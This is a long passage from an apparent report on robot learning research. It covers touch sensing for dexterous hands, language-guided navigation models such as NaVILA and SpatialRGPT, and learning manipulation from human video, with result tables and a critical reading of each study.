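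A visuotactile policy uses touch signals as well as images. In the simplest design, one network encodes the image as z_v, another encodes the touch readings as z_t, and the policy calculates the action a = π(z_v, z_t, q), where q is the list of joint angles. The joint angles also carry some information about force, because a finger that presses on something stops short of its target, so a robot without touch sensors can still detect some contacts.

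### Sixteen on/off signals

In *Rotating without Seeing*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2023) taught a robot hand to rotate objects without a camera. They attached 16 pressure sensors, costing about $12 each, to the palm, fingers and fingertips of a four-fingered Allegro hand.

Simulators are poor at reproducing the exact readings of such sensors, so the team reduced each reading to 1 if above a threshold and 0 if below. To match the simulation to the real hand, they only had to adjust the thresholds. One such signal provides little information about an object, but 16 of them have 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible combinations.

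They trained the policy with PPO on 8,192 simulated hands at once. The hand earned more reward the further it turned the object, and lost reward for dropping it or using a lot of force. During training, the simulator randomly switched off some active sensors and delayed their signals. As in Pinto's 2017 work, the network that estimated future rewards received exact information that the policy did not, such as the object's position.

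The team then tested the physical hand on five simple shapes and five household objects, including a tomato and a rubber duck. Each figure below is the average number of full turns in a 30-second trial, across three separately trained policies.

| Method | Simple shapes | Household objects |
|---|---|---|
| On/off touch signals | 3.43 | 2.48 |
| Continuous touch readings | 1.72 | 1.28 |
| No touch | 0.27 | 0.30 |
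| Replay of movements that worked in simulation | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The more detailed readings halved the hand's performance, probably because the simulated forces didn't match the real ones. Sensor coverage mattered more than detail. Removing either the fingertip sensors or the palm sensors cut how far the hand could turn a block from 4.9 turns to less than half a turn.

The comparison with no touch is flawed. For the block and the duck, the paper gives identical figures for a policy trained without touch and for one that lost its touch signals only after training. The second policy would do badly even if touch were unnecessary, because it had learned to depend on touch. In simulation, though, policies trained without touch also failed when they had to learn many objects at once.

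Richer touch signals can also transfer from simulation to a real hand. In *AnyRotate* (2024), another group used a dense touch signal to keep a plastic apple turning while the hand rolled over.

### Contacts as points in space

A robot can't determine from on/off signals alone which of two identical balls its hand is touching. *Robot Synesthesia* (Yuan, Che and colleagues, 2023), another paper from Wang's group, added a depth camera to the same kind of hand. The camera supplied 512 points on the surfaces in view. The computer calculated the position of each of the hand's 21 parts from the joint angles and added eight points per part. Whenever a sensor registered contact, the computer added eight more points at that sensor's position. With three sensors active, the policy received 512 + 168 + 24 = 704 points, each labeled with its source.

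This put touch and vision in the same coordinates, so the policy didn't have to learn where each sensor was in relation to the object. The team trained the policy with a teacher that knew the object's exact position and shape. Ji and colleagues later used a similar approach for ExBody2.

The table gives each policy's average number of full turns over five trials on the physical hand, each lasting up to 60 seconds.

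| Task | Touch only | Camera only | Camera and on/off signals | Camera, signals and contact points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two balls around each other | 15.6 | 10.1 | 18.8 | 22.9 |
| Four-way wrench | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Mixed objects, x-axis | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Mixed objects, y-axis | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Mixed objects, z-axis | 7.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.2 |

The contact points helped on four of the five tasks. With them, the hand turned the wrench more but dropped it after 43 seconds on average, while under the policies that barely turned the wrench, it held on for the full minute. With five trials each, the smaller differences could be luck.

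How a policy receives touch data seems to matter as much as the data itself. *Visible Touch* reached a similar conclusion in 2026 by drawing contact signals onto the camera image, which raised the success rate of one type of policy by 15.7 percentage points in simulated tasks.

### Learning from play

Pinto's group avoided the problem of simulating touch by collecting all its data on a real hand. Guzey, Evans and colleagues (2023) covered an Allegro hand with 15 touch pads for T-Dex, described in *Dexterity from Touch*. Each pad measures force in three directions at 16 points, so the 15 pads together produce 720 numbers per reading. A policy would normally need many demonstrations to learn which of those numbers matter.

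An operator first spent 2.5 hours playing with objects through the robot, grasping and pinching them without trying to finish any task. The team arranged the touch readings as small images and trained an encoder on them without labels, so clumsy and failed movements were useful too. The Dobb-E team later trained an encoder in much the same way on camera images from homes.

The operator then recorded six demonstrations of each task. The recordings totaled less than ten minutes of robot time, but collecting them took up to half an hour because the operator couldn't feel what the hand was touching and often failed.

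Like Holo-Dex, T-Dex copies the action from the most similar moment in the demonstrations, but it compares touch as well as images. It picks the moment with the smallest

d = d_v/D_v + d_t/D_t,

where d_v and d_t are the differences in the image and touch codes, and D_v and D_t are the largest such differences in the data. Suppose a finger is resting on a bottle lid. One recorded moment looks almost identical (0.1), but the finger wasn't touching the lid (0.8), so its total is 0.9. Another looks less similar (0.3) but has nearly the same contact (0.2), so its total is 0.5 and T-Dex chooses it. With images alone, the robot would have copied the wrong moment, and Guzey and colleagues saw it make this mistake.

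| Task | Images only | Touch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a joystick | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Take a cup out of another | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Take a bowl out of another | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Open a book | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Open a bottle | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 22% | 28% | 76% |

The rates are all multiples of 10 per cent, which would fit ten trials per task. Touch alone was useless when the hand had to find the object first. Replacing the pad readings with the forces commanded from the finger motors gave 38 per cent, so a hand can get some, but not most, of the benefit without touch sensors. The play data also mattered. An encoder trained only on the six demonstrations reached 48 per cent.

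T-Dex worked with three of four unfamiliar bowls and two of four unfamiliar cups, while the image-only version worked with one bowl. But ordinary behaviour cloning failed every time with so little data, even when it used touch. The results therefore don't show how much touch would help a policy trained on hundreds of demonstrations.

### Copying how hard a person squeezes

Operators who can't feel the object are poor at demonstrating how much force to use. In *Feel the Force*, Adeniji, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead recorded people doing the tasks with their own hands. Each person wore a glove with an AnySkin sensor under the thumb, while two cameras tracked the hand. The paper appeared in June 2025, soon after ARI began, and lists only university affiliations.

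The team recorded 30 demonstrations per task and used no robot data for training. The policy predicts where the gripper should go and how much force F̂ it should apply. The gripper then repeatedly adjusts its closing command g,

g_new = g + k(F̂ − F),

where F is the force at its own fingertip sensor and k is 0.001. If the target is 60 sensor units and the reading is 40, the command rises by 0.02. If the grip is too tight, the command falls. The adjustments stop when the difference is at most 5 units.

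| Task | Gripper with force target | Gripper that only opens or shuts |
|---|---|---|
| Put soft bread on a plate | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Lift one plastic cup from a stack | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Put an egg in a pot | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Put a bag of crisps on a plate | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Twist off a bottle cap | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The average with the force target was 77 per cent. Copying the distance between the person's finger and thumb never worked.

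These figures show that a robot does better when it controls force directly than when force is just one more input. They don't measure what happens without touch, because the other policies also received the force readings. In a simpler test, the policy picked up bread ten times out of ten even when it didn't receive the force reading. It could predict the right force from the camera-based positions, but the gripper still needed its sensor to apply that force.

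Force recordings from people were also better for training than those from teleoperation. The same method succeeded in only 28 per cent of trials when trained on 30 teleoperated demonstrations per task.

### Vision for the approach, touch for the contact

Plugging in a charger involves the same contacts in a kitchen as in a bedroom, although the rooms look different. *Touch begins where vision ends* (Zhao, Haldar and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the task into two stages. First, a vision-language model finds the socket in an image from an external camera, and the arm moves to a point near it, about 10 centimetres above in the case of a USB socket. A local policy then takes over, using a camera on the wrist and an AnySkin sensor in the gripper. This policy outputs movements relative to the gripper, so the socket's position in the room doesn't matter.

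The team recorded 32 demonstrations per task in front of a green screen, which software replaced with varied backgrounds. The robot then practised for 45 minutes, learning corrections to a fixed base policy, as in FISH. This time a person marked each success, and the reward also included the distance to the goal.

The team ran ten trials of each version, with the target in its training position.

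| Version | Plug in socket | USB | Card swipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only, no practice | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Camera and touch, no practice | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Camera only, after practice | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Camera and touch, after practice | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The paper reports that removing touch lowers success by 40 per cent on average. The drop, measured after practice, is 40 percentage points, from 93 to 53 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the card-swiping task. In that task, the card blocked the wrist camera's view of the card reader, and the robot never succeeded without touch. In the plug task, touch was unnecessary after 45 minutes of practice.

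After practice with touch, the robot also put a key in a lock nine times out of ten, but the team gives no result for practice without touch. Before practice, it succeeded five times out of ten with or without touch. Every version, including the one with only a camera, picked up a piece of bread in all ten trials. This contrasts with the crushed bread in *Feel the Force*, perhaps because the bread, the gripper or the standard for success differed.

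With new backgrounds and positions, the full system succeeded in 108 of 120 trials when a person placed the gripper near the target, and in 56 of 75 when the vision-language model chose the starting point. In the second case, finding the right place was a bigger problem than the contact itself.

### RUKA and its tendons

The Allegro hand costs about $15,000 and is larger than a person's. In April 2025, Pinto's group released plans for a human-sized, five-fingered hand whose parts cost less than $1,300 (Zorin, Guzey and colleagues, *RUKA*, 2025). It takes a day to print and about seven hours to assemble.

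The RUKA hand has 15 degrees of freedom but only 11 motors. The motors sit in the forearm and pull the fingers closed with braided fishing line, while springs pull them open. This keeps the fingers slim, but the lines stretch and rub, so a motor's position doesn't reliably give a joint's angle. Some hands measure the angles with encoders in the joints, but these encoders are expensive and break easily.

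The team left out the encoders and put a motion-capture glove, made for people, on the robot hand. They sent it varied motor commands and recorded where its fingertips went. A network then learned the reverse, predicting the motor positions m from the desired fingertip position p and the ten before it, by minimising

‖m_t − f(p_t, p_t−1, …, p_t−10)‖².

After training, the robot no longer needs the glove. A person can wear one instead, and the network turns the person's fingertip positions into motor commands. The approach depends on the robot hand having nearly the same shape as a human hand.

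The RUKA hand had no touch sensors, but its fingers held a 6-kilogram bag, compared with 3.6 kilograms for the Allegro hand. It reproduced 29 of 33 standard human grasps and ran for 20 hours without a significant loss of motor precision.

RUKA's successor, *Ruka-v2* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026, while Pinto was running ARI, although it lists only New York University as an affiliation. *Ruka-v2* adds a wrist, sideways finger movement and soft eFlesh fingertips, which can hold touch sensors. It also introduces detachable magnetic joint sensors, because the motion-capture gloves had made RUKA's controller expensive to copy. In tests, operators finished tasks in about half the time with the new hand.

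### Three fingers instead of five

Human-like hands suit human tools and human demonstrations, but they may not be the best shape for every job. Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025), in *House of Dextra*, a study from Wang's group, had a computer design the hand and its policy together. It looked for the design G with the highest

max over π of J(π, G),

where J is the expected total reward when policy π controls hand G.

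Because training a new policy for every design would take too long, the team trained shared policies on thousands of random hands, with a description of the hand as one of the inputs. They could then score about 2,000 designs in six and a half hours. Printing, assembling and preparing the best-scoring one took another 15 hours.

The best hand for rotating objects had three evenly spaced fingers. The physical version fully rotated 15 of 17 unfamiliar objects within a minute, without a camera or touch sensors. A human-like hand with five fingers fully rotated only three of them.

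This qualifies the finding by Yin and colleagues that touch is essential for rotation. Without it, their Allegro hand could rotate objects by at most half a turn. The three-fingered hand shifts an object so little while turning it that sensing the object's position matters less. However, the design is specialized for rotation. When the goal was to pick objects up from a table, the search produced hands with five fingers.

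### Household challenges without touch

Benjie Holson, who writes a newsletter about robotics, designed the household challenges that Physical Intelligence completed without force sensors. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he wrote that existing robots had no sense of touch, no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. He set challenges that he expected to require progress on these weaknesses. According to Physical Intelligence, the tasks included using a key, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan.

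Holson expected the hardest challenges to take a year or more, but the company completed almost the whole set within three months. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

This is good evidence that many tasks that seem to need touch don't strictly require it. It is weaker evidence about whether touch would help, because the robots still failed about half the time and nobody ran the same policies with touch sensors for comparison. *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports. Here’s Why* also points out shortcuts, such as using a wooden block in place of dog waste.

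The robots also had far more data, up to nine hours for most tasks, while T-Dex used less than ten minutes of demonstrations per task and 2.5 hours of play shared across all five tasks. Touch may therefore partly substitute for data. The plug results from Zhao and colleagues fit this explanation, since touch helped before practice but not after it.

Holson has since set harder challenges. One, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, is to catch an egg thrown from at least 3 feet away, which tests speed as well as a gentle grip.

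### Where touch still helps

*Visible Touch* later added touch to π0.5, the kind of model that had done so well without it, and this raised its success rate by 30 percentage points on four physical tasks involving a lot of contact.

A robot may not need touch sensors once it has finished training. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (November 2026) describes TacitTouch, a policy that uses touch data only during training. It succeeded in 72.5 per cent of physical trials, compared with 50 per cent for a policy trained without touch data.

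| Task in dim images | π0.5, never had touch | TacitTouch, touch in training only | SimpleTouch, touch throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort balls | 65% | 85% | 100% |
| Insert a USB plug | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Wipe a board | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| Move crisps | 35% | 80% | 90% |

The policy with touch sensors throughout had its largest lead over π0.5, 55 percentage points, when moving crisps. None of the three policies could insert the USB plug reliably, so touch alone does not solve precise insertion. *SimpleTouch* (2026) also found that policies with touch could misread contact or slip if they combined touch poorly with vision.

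Across these studies, touch helped most when the hand or the object blocked the camera's view, as in unstacking cups and swiping a card. Controlling force mattered most for things that break or deform, such as eggs and crisps. The benefit was smaller when the camera could see the contact and the robot had practised, or when the object could tolerate a rough grip.

The founders' groups tested touch sensing on robot arms and hands at a table, mostly for a minute or a few minutes at a time. A humanoid that walks to a cupboard for a cup may arrive with its hand several centimetres out of place, and touch can't guide its fingers until they reach the cup.

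## How did Wang's work with Nvidia connect language to movement?

A robot that can balance and grip still has to connect a request such as "put the cup in the kitchen cupboard" with what its camera shows and where its legs should go. Wang worked on this problem with researchers at Nvidia in 2024 and 2025. Their main robot system, NaVILA, steers walking robots by written instructions. *NaVILA* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024) lists Wang under both UC San Diego and Nvidia. Its lead author is An-Chieh Cheng, not ARI's Xuxin Cheng. According to Wang's list of papers, both Chengs worked on EgoVLA, a 2025 model that learned from first-person video.

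### From pictures and words to actions

NaVILA is a vision-language-action model. Such a model starts as a vision-language model, which has learned from internet data to answer written questions about pictures. Its language model processes text as tokens, small units that are each represented by a list of numbers. A vision encoder turns an image into similar lists, and a small network called a projector converts them to the format of the word tokens. The language model then processes pictures and words as one sequence and predicts its answer one token at a time.

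To control a robot, the model also has to output actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this as

π(A | I, ℓ, q),

the probability of a chunk of actions A given the images I, the instruction ℓ and the robot's proprioception q.

RT-2, the first model of this kind, treated actions as text. It divided each range of movement into small bins and gave every bin a token. If a joint can turn up to 10 degrees either way in one step, 200 bins would each cover 0.1 degrees. A humanoid with 29 joints would need 29 tokens per step, or 1,450 a second at 50 steps a second. The largest version of RT-2 produced only one to three actions a second.

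Many newer models use flow matching instead. They start with random numbers for a whole chunk of actions and improve them in small steps,

A ← A + δ·v(A, o),

where o is the observation and v is a network that has learned which way to shift the numbers so that they resemble demonstrated actions. With δ at 0.1, this takes ten steps. Physical Intelligence's π0 produces a chunk in 73 milliseconds this way and can control a robot at up to 50 actions a second.

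NaVILA's language model outputs a short command in English, such as "turn right 30 degrees", rather than bins or joint angles. A separate policy then moves the legs to carry out the command. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that a model trained mostly on language would handle words better than precise motor commands.

### One instruction, step by step

Suppose someone tells a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to leave the room, turn right, enter the room ahead and stop at the table.

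1. A computer collects the latest camera image and a sample of earlier ones, always including the first. Short labels in the text separate the current view from the history.
2. The language model, which has 8 billion parameters, processes the images and the instruction and outputs a command, such as "move forward 75 cm".
3. A simple text-matching program extracts the type of movement and the number.
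4. The system converts these into a speed and a duration. The robot always walks at 0.5 metres a second and turns at 30 degrees a second, so 75 centimetres takes 1.5 seconds and a 30-degree turn takes one.
5. The leg policy receives the speed, the robot's proprioception and a height map of the ground nearby from a laser scanner (LiDAR). It sets target angles for the 12 leg joints.
6. The cycle repeats with a new image until the language model outputs "stop".

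The team trained the leg policy in simulation with PPO, the algorithm behind Wang's humanoid controllers.

The language model takes about 0.6 seconds to produce a command on a desktop graphics card, which is too slow to control balance. In the simple model of a standing humanoid described earlier, a balance error of 1 centimetre grows to almost 4 centimetres in that time. The leg policy is a much smaller network, so it can react many times between commands. The route rarely requires a new decision more than about once a second.

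Cheng and colleagues also stored the language model's parameters at lower precision, which cut the time per command to 0.37 seconds and halved the memory it needed. The model's success rate on a navigation benchmark fell by only 1.5 percentage points. They expected this version to fit on the robot's own computer but left that for later work.

### Simulated houses and YouTube tours

Much of the training data came from R2R-CE and RxR-CE, two collections of written directions for routes through scanned buildings. A simulated robot followed the shortest path along each route while the computer recorded its view and the correct next movement. The team merged up to three identical steps, so two 25-centimetre steps became one command to move 50 centimetres. They also increased the share of examples in which the correct command was "stop". Without this adjustment, success on R2R-CE fell from 49.7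 to 30.0 per cent.

The rest included ordinary questions about pictures, to preserve the model's general knowledge, and 2,000 YouTube videos that people filmed while touring places on foot. Software selected 20,000 varied stretches of these videos and estimated how far the camera had moved and turned. A vision-language model described each stretch, and a language model rewrote the description as an instruction.

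The two-level design makes these videos usable because a command like "move forward 75 cm" means the same thing for a person and a robot dog, even though a video of someone walking down a corridor contains no joint angles for the robot.

### Results in simulation and outdoors

On R2R-CE, NaVILA reached the goal on 54.0 per cent of routes through unfamiliar buildings. NaVid, the best earlier system with a single ordinary camera, reached it on 37.0 per cent. Systems with panoramic cameras, depth sensing and a route planner trained in the simulator scored up to 61 per cent. On RxR-CE, NaVILA scored 49.3 per cent and the best of those systems scored 68.5 per cent.

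These benchmarks don't account for the robot's body, so a simulated robot can pass through a 10-centimetre gap between two sofas. The team therefore used 1,077 of the R2R routes to build a harder test in which the robot has legs and can get stuck.

| Leg control | Success with Go2 | Success with H1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that senses the terrain | 50.2% | 45.3% |
| Policy that doesn't | 36.2% | 24.4% |

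If every command had been carried out perfectly, the success rate would have been 51.3 per cent. Errors in movement therefore lowered the Go2's success rate by about 1 percentage point and the H1's by about 6 when the robots could sense the terrain. The paper's text gives losses of 15 and 27 points, which match the results without terrain sensing. Nearly half of the routes would have failed even with perfect execution, so the language model was the main weakness.

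The team then gave 25 instructions to a physical Go2, three times each. Simple instructions had one or two steps, and complex ones had at least three and led through several rooms or past several landmarks. For comparison, the team also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of NaVILA trained without the YouTube videos. The last row averages the published rates, weighted by the number of trials inferred from them.

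| Instructions | NaVILA | NaVILA without videos | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace, simple | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Workspace, complex | 80% | 73% | 33% |
| Home, simple | 100% | 47% | 53% |
| Home, complex | 67% | 40% | 0% |
| Outdoors, simple | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Outdoors, complex | 83% | 0% | 50% |
| All | 88% | 44% | 43% |

The videos added only 4.3 percentage points on R2R-CE, but they doubled the success rate on the physical robot. The largest gain was outdoors, probably because the simulated routes were all indoors. There were only about 15 outdoor trials, but a change from no successes to 14 is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with GPT-4o is a weaker test of NaVILA's quality, since OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-4o for navigation. The team didn't run NaVid on the robot.

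The same language model also steered a Booster T1 humanoid without further training, although the T1's camera was at a different height. The robot followed 93 per cent of simple and 67 per cent of complex instructions in the workspace, and 89 per cent of simple instructions outdoors.

### Judging distance from a picture

NaVILA's commands contain distances, so its language model has to estimate how far away things are. Vision-language models were poor at this in 2024. Six months before NaVILA, *SpatialRGPT* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) presented a model that answers questions about marked parts of a picture. An-Chieh Cheng again led the work, and Wang is again listed with both UC San Diego and Nvidia.

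A user draws a box around each object, or outlines it, and can then ask how far Region 1 is from Region 2. This avoids confusion when a picture contains several identical cups. The model combines the image features inside each outline into a region token. In its simplest form, this is an average,

r = Σᵢ mᵢfᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ,

where fᵢ is the list of features at point i, and mᵢ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside.

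Another program estimates the relative depth of every point in the picture. The image encoder processes this depth map as if it were a second picture, and a separate connector turns the result into a depth token for each region. Both tokens then take the region's place in the written question. The model can also work without the depth map.

To get enough training questions, the team wrote software that builds a rough 3D model of a photograph. It outlines the objects and estimates their depth in metres and the camera's focal length. A point u pixels to the right of the image's centre, at depth Z, is

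X = uZ / f

metres to the right of the camera, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose that f is 600. A cup 150 pixels to the left at a depth of 2 metres is 0.5 metres left of centre, and a box 100 pixels to the right at 3 metres is 0.5 metres right of it. If they are at the same height, they are √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 metres, apart. From such calculations on a million photographs, the software produced 8.7 million questions and answers.

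The table compares the largest version with two OpenAI models that received the objects' names. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 25 per cent of the true value.

| Question | SpatialRGPT | GPT-4V | GPT-4, no picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, such as left or right | 93% | 58% | 58% |
| Direction | 95% | 44% | 35% |
| Straight-line distance | 46% | 30% | 22% |
| Width | 49% | 51% | 52% |
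| Height | 62% | 68% | 48% |

GPT-4 did well on width without a picture because it could guess from the object's name. On comparisons, the picture barely helped GPT-4V.

Most of SpatialRGPT's advantage came from its training questions. A model of the same design answered 40 per cent of the comparisons correctly without them. Training on them raised this to 90 per cent, and adding the depth map raised it to 92 per cent.

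Fewer than half of the distance estimates were within 25 per cent of the true distance. For a cup 60 centimetres from a robot's hand, a 25 per cent error is 15 centimetres, which is small enough for walking towards the cup but too large for grasping it. The estimates may still be useful as a reward. In a test with a physical robot, the estimated distance between its fingertip and a green cube fell steadily as the finger approached. Other researchers have since adopted the test questions, and *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (2025) uses them as its main benchmark.

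### Marking an object once in a video

A robot walking through a flat may never have the cup and the cupboard in view at the same time. *3D Aware Region Prompted Vision Language Model* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to video with a model called SR-3D. The paper appeared in September 2025, while ARI was in business, and lists Wang only under UC San Diego, with co-authors at Nvidia and MIT. Wang may have left Nvidia by then, but an affiliation line is weak evidence of employment dates.

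SR-3D calculates a 3D position for every point in each image and puts the positions from all frames in one coordinate system. It encodes each position as a list of numbers, which it adds to the matching image token. Two views of the same cup therefore carry nearly the same position, so a user has to mark the cup in only one of the 32 frames. SR-3D can also use positions that other software estimates from an ordinary video.

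On the team's own questions about marked objects in scanned rooms, SR-3D got 79.5 per cent of comparisons right, while GPT-4o got 53.7 per cent right with the video and 56.5 per cent without it. On questions about widths, heights and distances, SR-3D scored 83.3 per cent and GPT-4o at most 67.0 per cent.

Results on VSI-Bench, a test by other researchers, were more uneven. SR-3D scored 82.3 per cent on judging the relative direction of objects, compared with 95.8 for people, and 57.3 per cent on choosing the nearest of several objects, compared with 94.7 for people. It was slightly better than people at estimating distances in metres, scoring 52.8 against 47.0.

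SR-3D outputs text and doesn't move a robot. On ScanQA, a set of questions about scanned rooms, it scored 109.3 on a measure of agreement with human answers, compared with 102.7 for NaVILA's language model. A robot that combined the two might follow instructions better, but neither paper tests this.

### Where two levels lose information

NaVILA's language model has only a few kinds of command, and none for crouching, stepping sideways or lifting a foot over a cable. It also can't correct a movement while the legs are carrying it out, and can respond only when it processes the next image. If the robot walks 10 degrees off course, it will be 13 centimetres to one side after 75 centimetres. Short commands keep such errors small, but over 3 metres the same deviation would put the robot half a metre off, enough to miss a doorway.

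Errors pass between the language model and the leg policy in both directions. When the leg policy steers around a chair, it sends the language model no message, so the language model has to infer the detour from the next image. The leg policy also walks the robot through the wrong door if the language model picks it. In one failure that Cheng and colleagues describe, the robot set off correctly down a hallway towards a bedroom, drifted off course and never recovered. The training routes followed the shortest path, so they contained few examples of recovery.

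A robot that has to handle objects also needs to stop within reach of them. Indoors, the Go2 stopped 1.2 to 1.8 metres from its target on average, which would be too far for a humanoid to reach a cupboard shelf.

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a wheeled robot. (This group is at Tongji University and doesn't include ARI's Wang.) One system chose points to drive to and left the driving to a separate controller. The other used a single network to choose every small step. Each system followed 100 instructions in ten places.

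| | Planner and controller | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target area | 51% | 22% |
| Also stopped in the right place | 37% | 17% |
| Hit something | 7% | 51% |

The first system also had a panoramic camera, LiDAR and a map, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The LiDAR probably contributed more to the low collision rate than the division into levels did. NaVILA's leg policy also had LiDAR, and its improvement over the policy that couldn't sense the terrain supports this explanation.

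The survey classifies NaVILA as a single-network system because its language model outputs movement commands directly rather than points on a map, but Kadam and Parsa classify it as hierarchical because a separate policy moves the legs.

### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model learns the whole path from images and words to motor commands. Training can therefore adjust any part of the network to correct a movement error, whereas NaVILA's leg policy had no influence on how its language model learned. The disadvantage is that training takes a lot of robot data. π0 needed about 10,000 hours of recordings, and a new type of robot usually needs recordings of its own.

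End-to-end models can also fail to connect words with movement. Kadam and Parsa describe tests in which π0 and OpenVLA, another single-network model, fell from above 90 per cent success to zero when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. The newer π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one set of tasks. In a second study, the instruction had little effect on what many models did. With NaVILA, a person can at least read each command and tell whether an error came from the language model or the legs.

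Several recent models fall between the two designs. π0.5 is one network, but it predicts a written subtask before it predicts the movements. Nvidia's GR00T N1 has a vision-language model that runs 10 times a second and a faster part that outputs 120 actions a second. The vision-language model sends the faster part a list of numbers instead of words, and Nvidia trained the two together, so the message can contain details that a short sentence would leave out, although people can't read it.

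*LynxScenes* (2026) describes a trend in navigation towards models that turn images and instructions directly into continuous motion. Qwen-VLA, a single model for navigation and handling objects, reached 59.6 per cent on RxR in May 2026, about 10 percentage points above NaVILA's result. The two-speed approach has also improved. In *HAVANA* (2026), the slow planner takes 0.15 seconds and the fast policy takes 0.017 seconds. But the system reached the goal on only 27 per cent of routes with an H1, compared with 12 per cent for the better of two rivals.

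Written commands are hardest to use with humanoids that have to walk and use their hands. WholeBodyVLA, released in December 2025, replaces the words with learned codes for movements and leaves balance to a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 78.0 per cent of trials on a physical humanoid, compared with 56.7 per cent for a version of OpenVLA and 64.0 per cent for a system of separate modules. SENTINEL converts instructions directly into joint movements, but it relies on proprioception and has no camera, so it can't locate objects such as a cup. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 supports whole-body control through SONIC, the separately trained motion controller, so even Nvidia's newer humanoid software can keep language and balance in different networks.

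## Can robots learn from recordings of people?

NaVILA learned partly from videos of people walking, but videos of people using their hands are harder to learn from. A recording of someone opening an oven shows where the fingers went, but a robot with a two-fingered gripper can't simply repeat the movement.

ARI's plan depended on solving this problem. Wang wanted robots to learn from people as well as from teleoperation. According to Pulse 2.0's *Assured Robot Intelligence Joins Meta*, Wang also believed that the general-purpose agent would be a humanoid. The two ideas fit together because a robot with a person's shape can copy people more directly. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explained the appeal of learning from people in *EgoVLA*, a paper from Wang's group, by noting that if people count as a kind of robot, 8 billion of them are already working in all the places where a robot might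 be useful.

### The embodiment gap

A recording of a person doesn't supply observations or actions in a form that a robot can use, for several reasons that together make up the embodiment gap:

- A person can bend most finger joints separately. The H1's hands have too few motors for that, and a simple gripper can only open and close.
- A camera in a pair of glasses moves whenever the wearer's head does, while a robot's camera may be fixed and at a different height.
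- A policy trained on images of human hands has no experience of images with a metal gripper in them.
- A video contains no joint angles or motor commands, so software has to estimate the hand's movement from the images.
- A video doesn't show how hard the fingers press. The glove in *Feel the Force* measured this, but a camera can't.

Pinto's group dealt with most of these differences by replacing the images with points in space that represented the hand, the gripper and the object. This let the group train policies without any robot data. Wang's group kept the images and combined recordings of people with a smaller amount of robot data.

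### Hands and grippers as points

For *Point Policy*, Haldar and Pinto (2025) filmed people doing tasks at the robot's table with two fixed cameras. Software found the tips of the thumb and index finger in both views and calculated their positions in space. The midpoint between the tips became the gripper's position, and the hand's rotation became the gripper's rotation. The gripper counted as closed when the tips were less than 7 centimetres apart, so someone holding a jar 8 centimetres wide would not register as gripping it.

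For each task, a person also marked a few important points on the object in a single frame. A ready-made model found the matching points in the other recordings, and a second model tracked them through each video. The policy received only the recent positions of these points and predicted where the gripper's points should go next. Because a gripper is rigid, a few predicted points are enough to determine its position and rotation.

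The team recorded 190 human demonstrations of eight tasks, such as folding a towel and putting a bowl in an oven. A Franka arm then succeeded in 106 of 120 trials with the objects used in training and 82 of 110 with new objects. Policies that learned from images of the same demonstrations succeeded once in 240 trials with the training objects. The best competing method, MT-π, which uses both images and points, succeeded in 16 of 120 trials with the training objects and one of 110 with new ones. The comparison puts MT-π at a disadvantage, because its designers meant it to learn from human and robot data together.

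Accurate depth mattered as much as the points themselves. When Haldar and Pinto measured depth with a depth camera instead of by comparing the two views, success on three tasks fell from 90 per cent to zero. An older point-based method from the group, which had also scored zero with the depth camera, succeeded in 44 of 60 trials when given the more accurate positions.

They also recorded an equal number of teleoperated demonstrations for four of the tasks. Policies trained on the human recordings succeeded in 53 of 60 trials, and policies trained on the robot recordings succeeded in 43. Policies trained on both succeeded in 45, with most of the drop from 53 coming from the task of standing a bottle upright. The team found teleoperation awkward for complicated movements, which made the robot recordings noisier. People and robots may also have done the task in different ways.

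The method reduces a scene to a few points and discards everything else, so background clutter had little effect, but the policy also can't detect an obstacle in its path. The method also needed calibrated cameras in the room, so people couldn't record demonstrations while going about their day.

### One oven door, from glasses to gripper

Three months later, *EgoZero* (Liu, Adeniji and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed cameras with Project Aria glasses, which Meta makes for research. The paper appeared in May, about when ARI began, and lists New York University as Pinto's only affiliation. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task in two or three places, which took about 20 minutes per task. A demonstration of opening a toaster oven becomes a robot command in five steps.

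First, the glasses record colour images, and their software estimates the position of the wearer's head and palm. It doesn't locate the fingertips.

Second, another model, HaMeR, estimates 21 points on the hand from the image. HaMeR is poor at judging how far away the hand is but better at judging its shape, so the computer takes the shape from HaMeR and the location from the glasses:

h̃ₜ = T₀⁻¹ Tₜ Hₜ Ĥₜ⁻¹ hₜ

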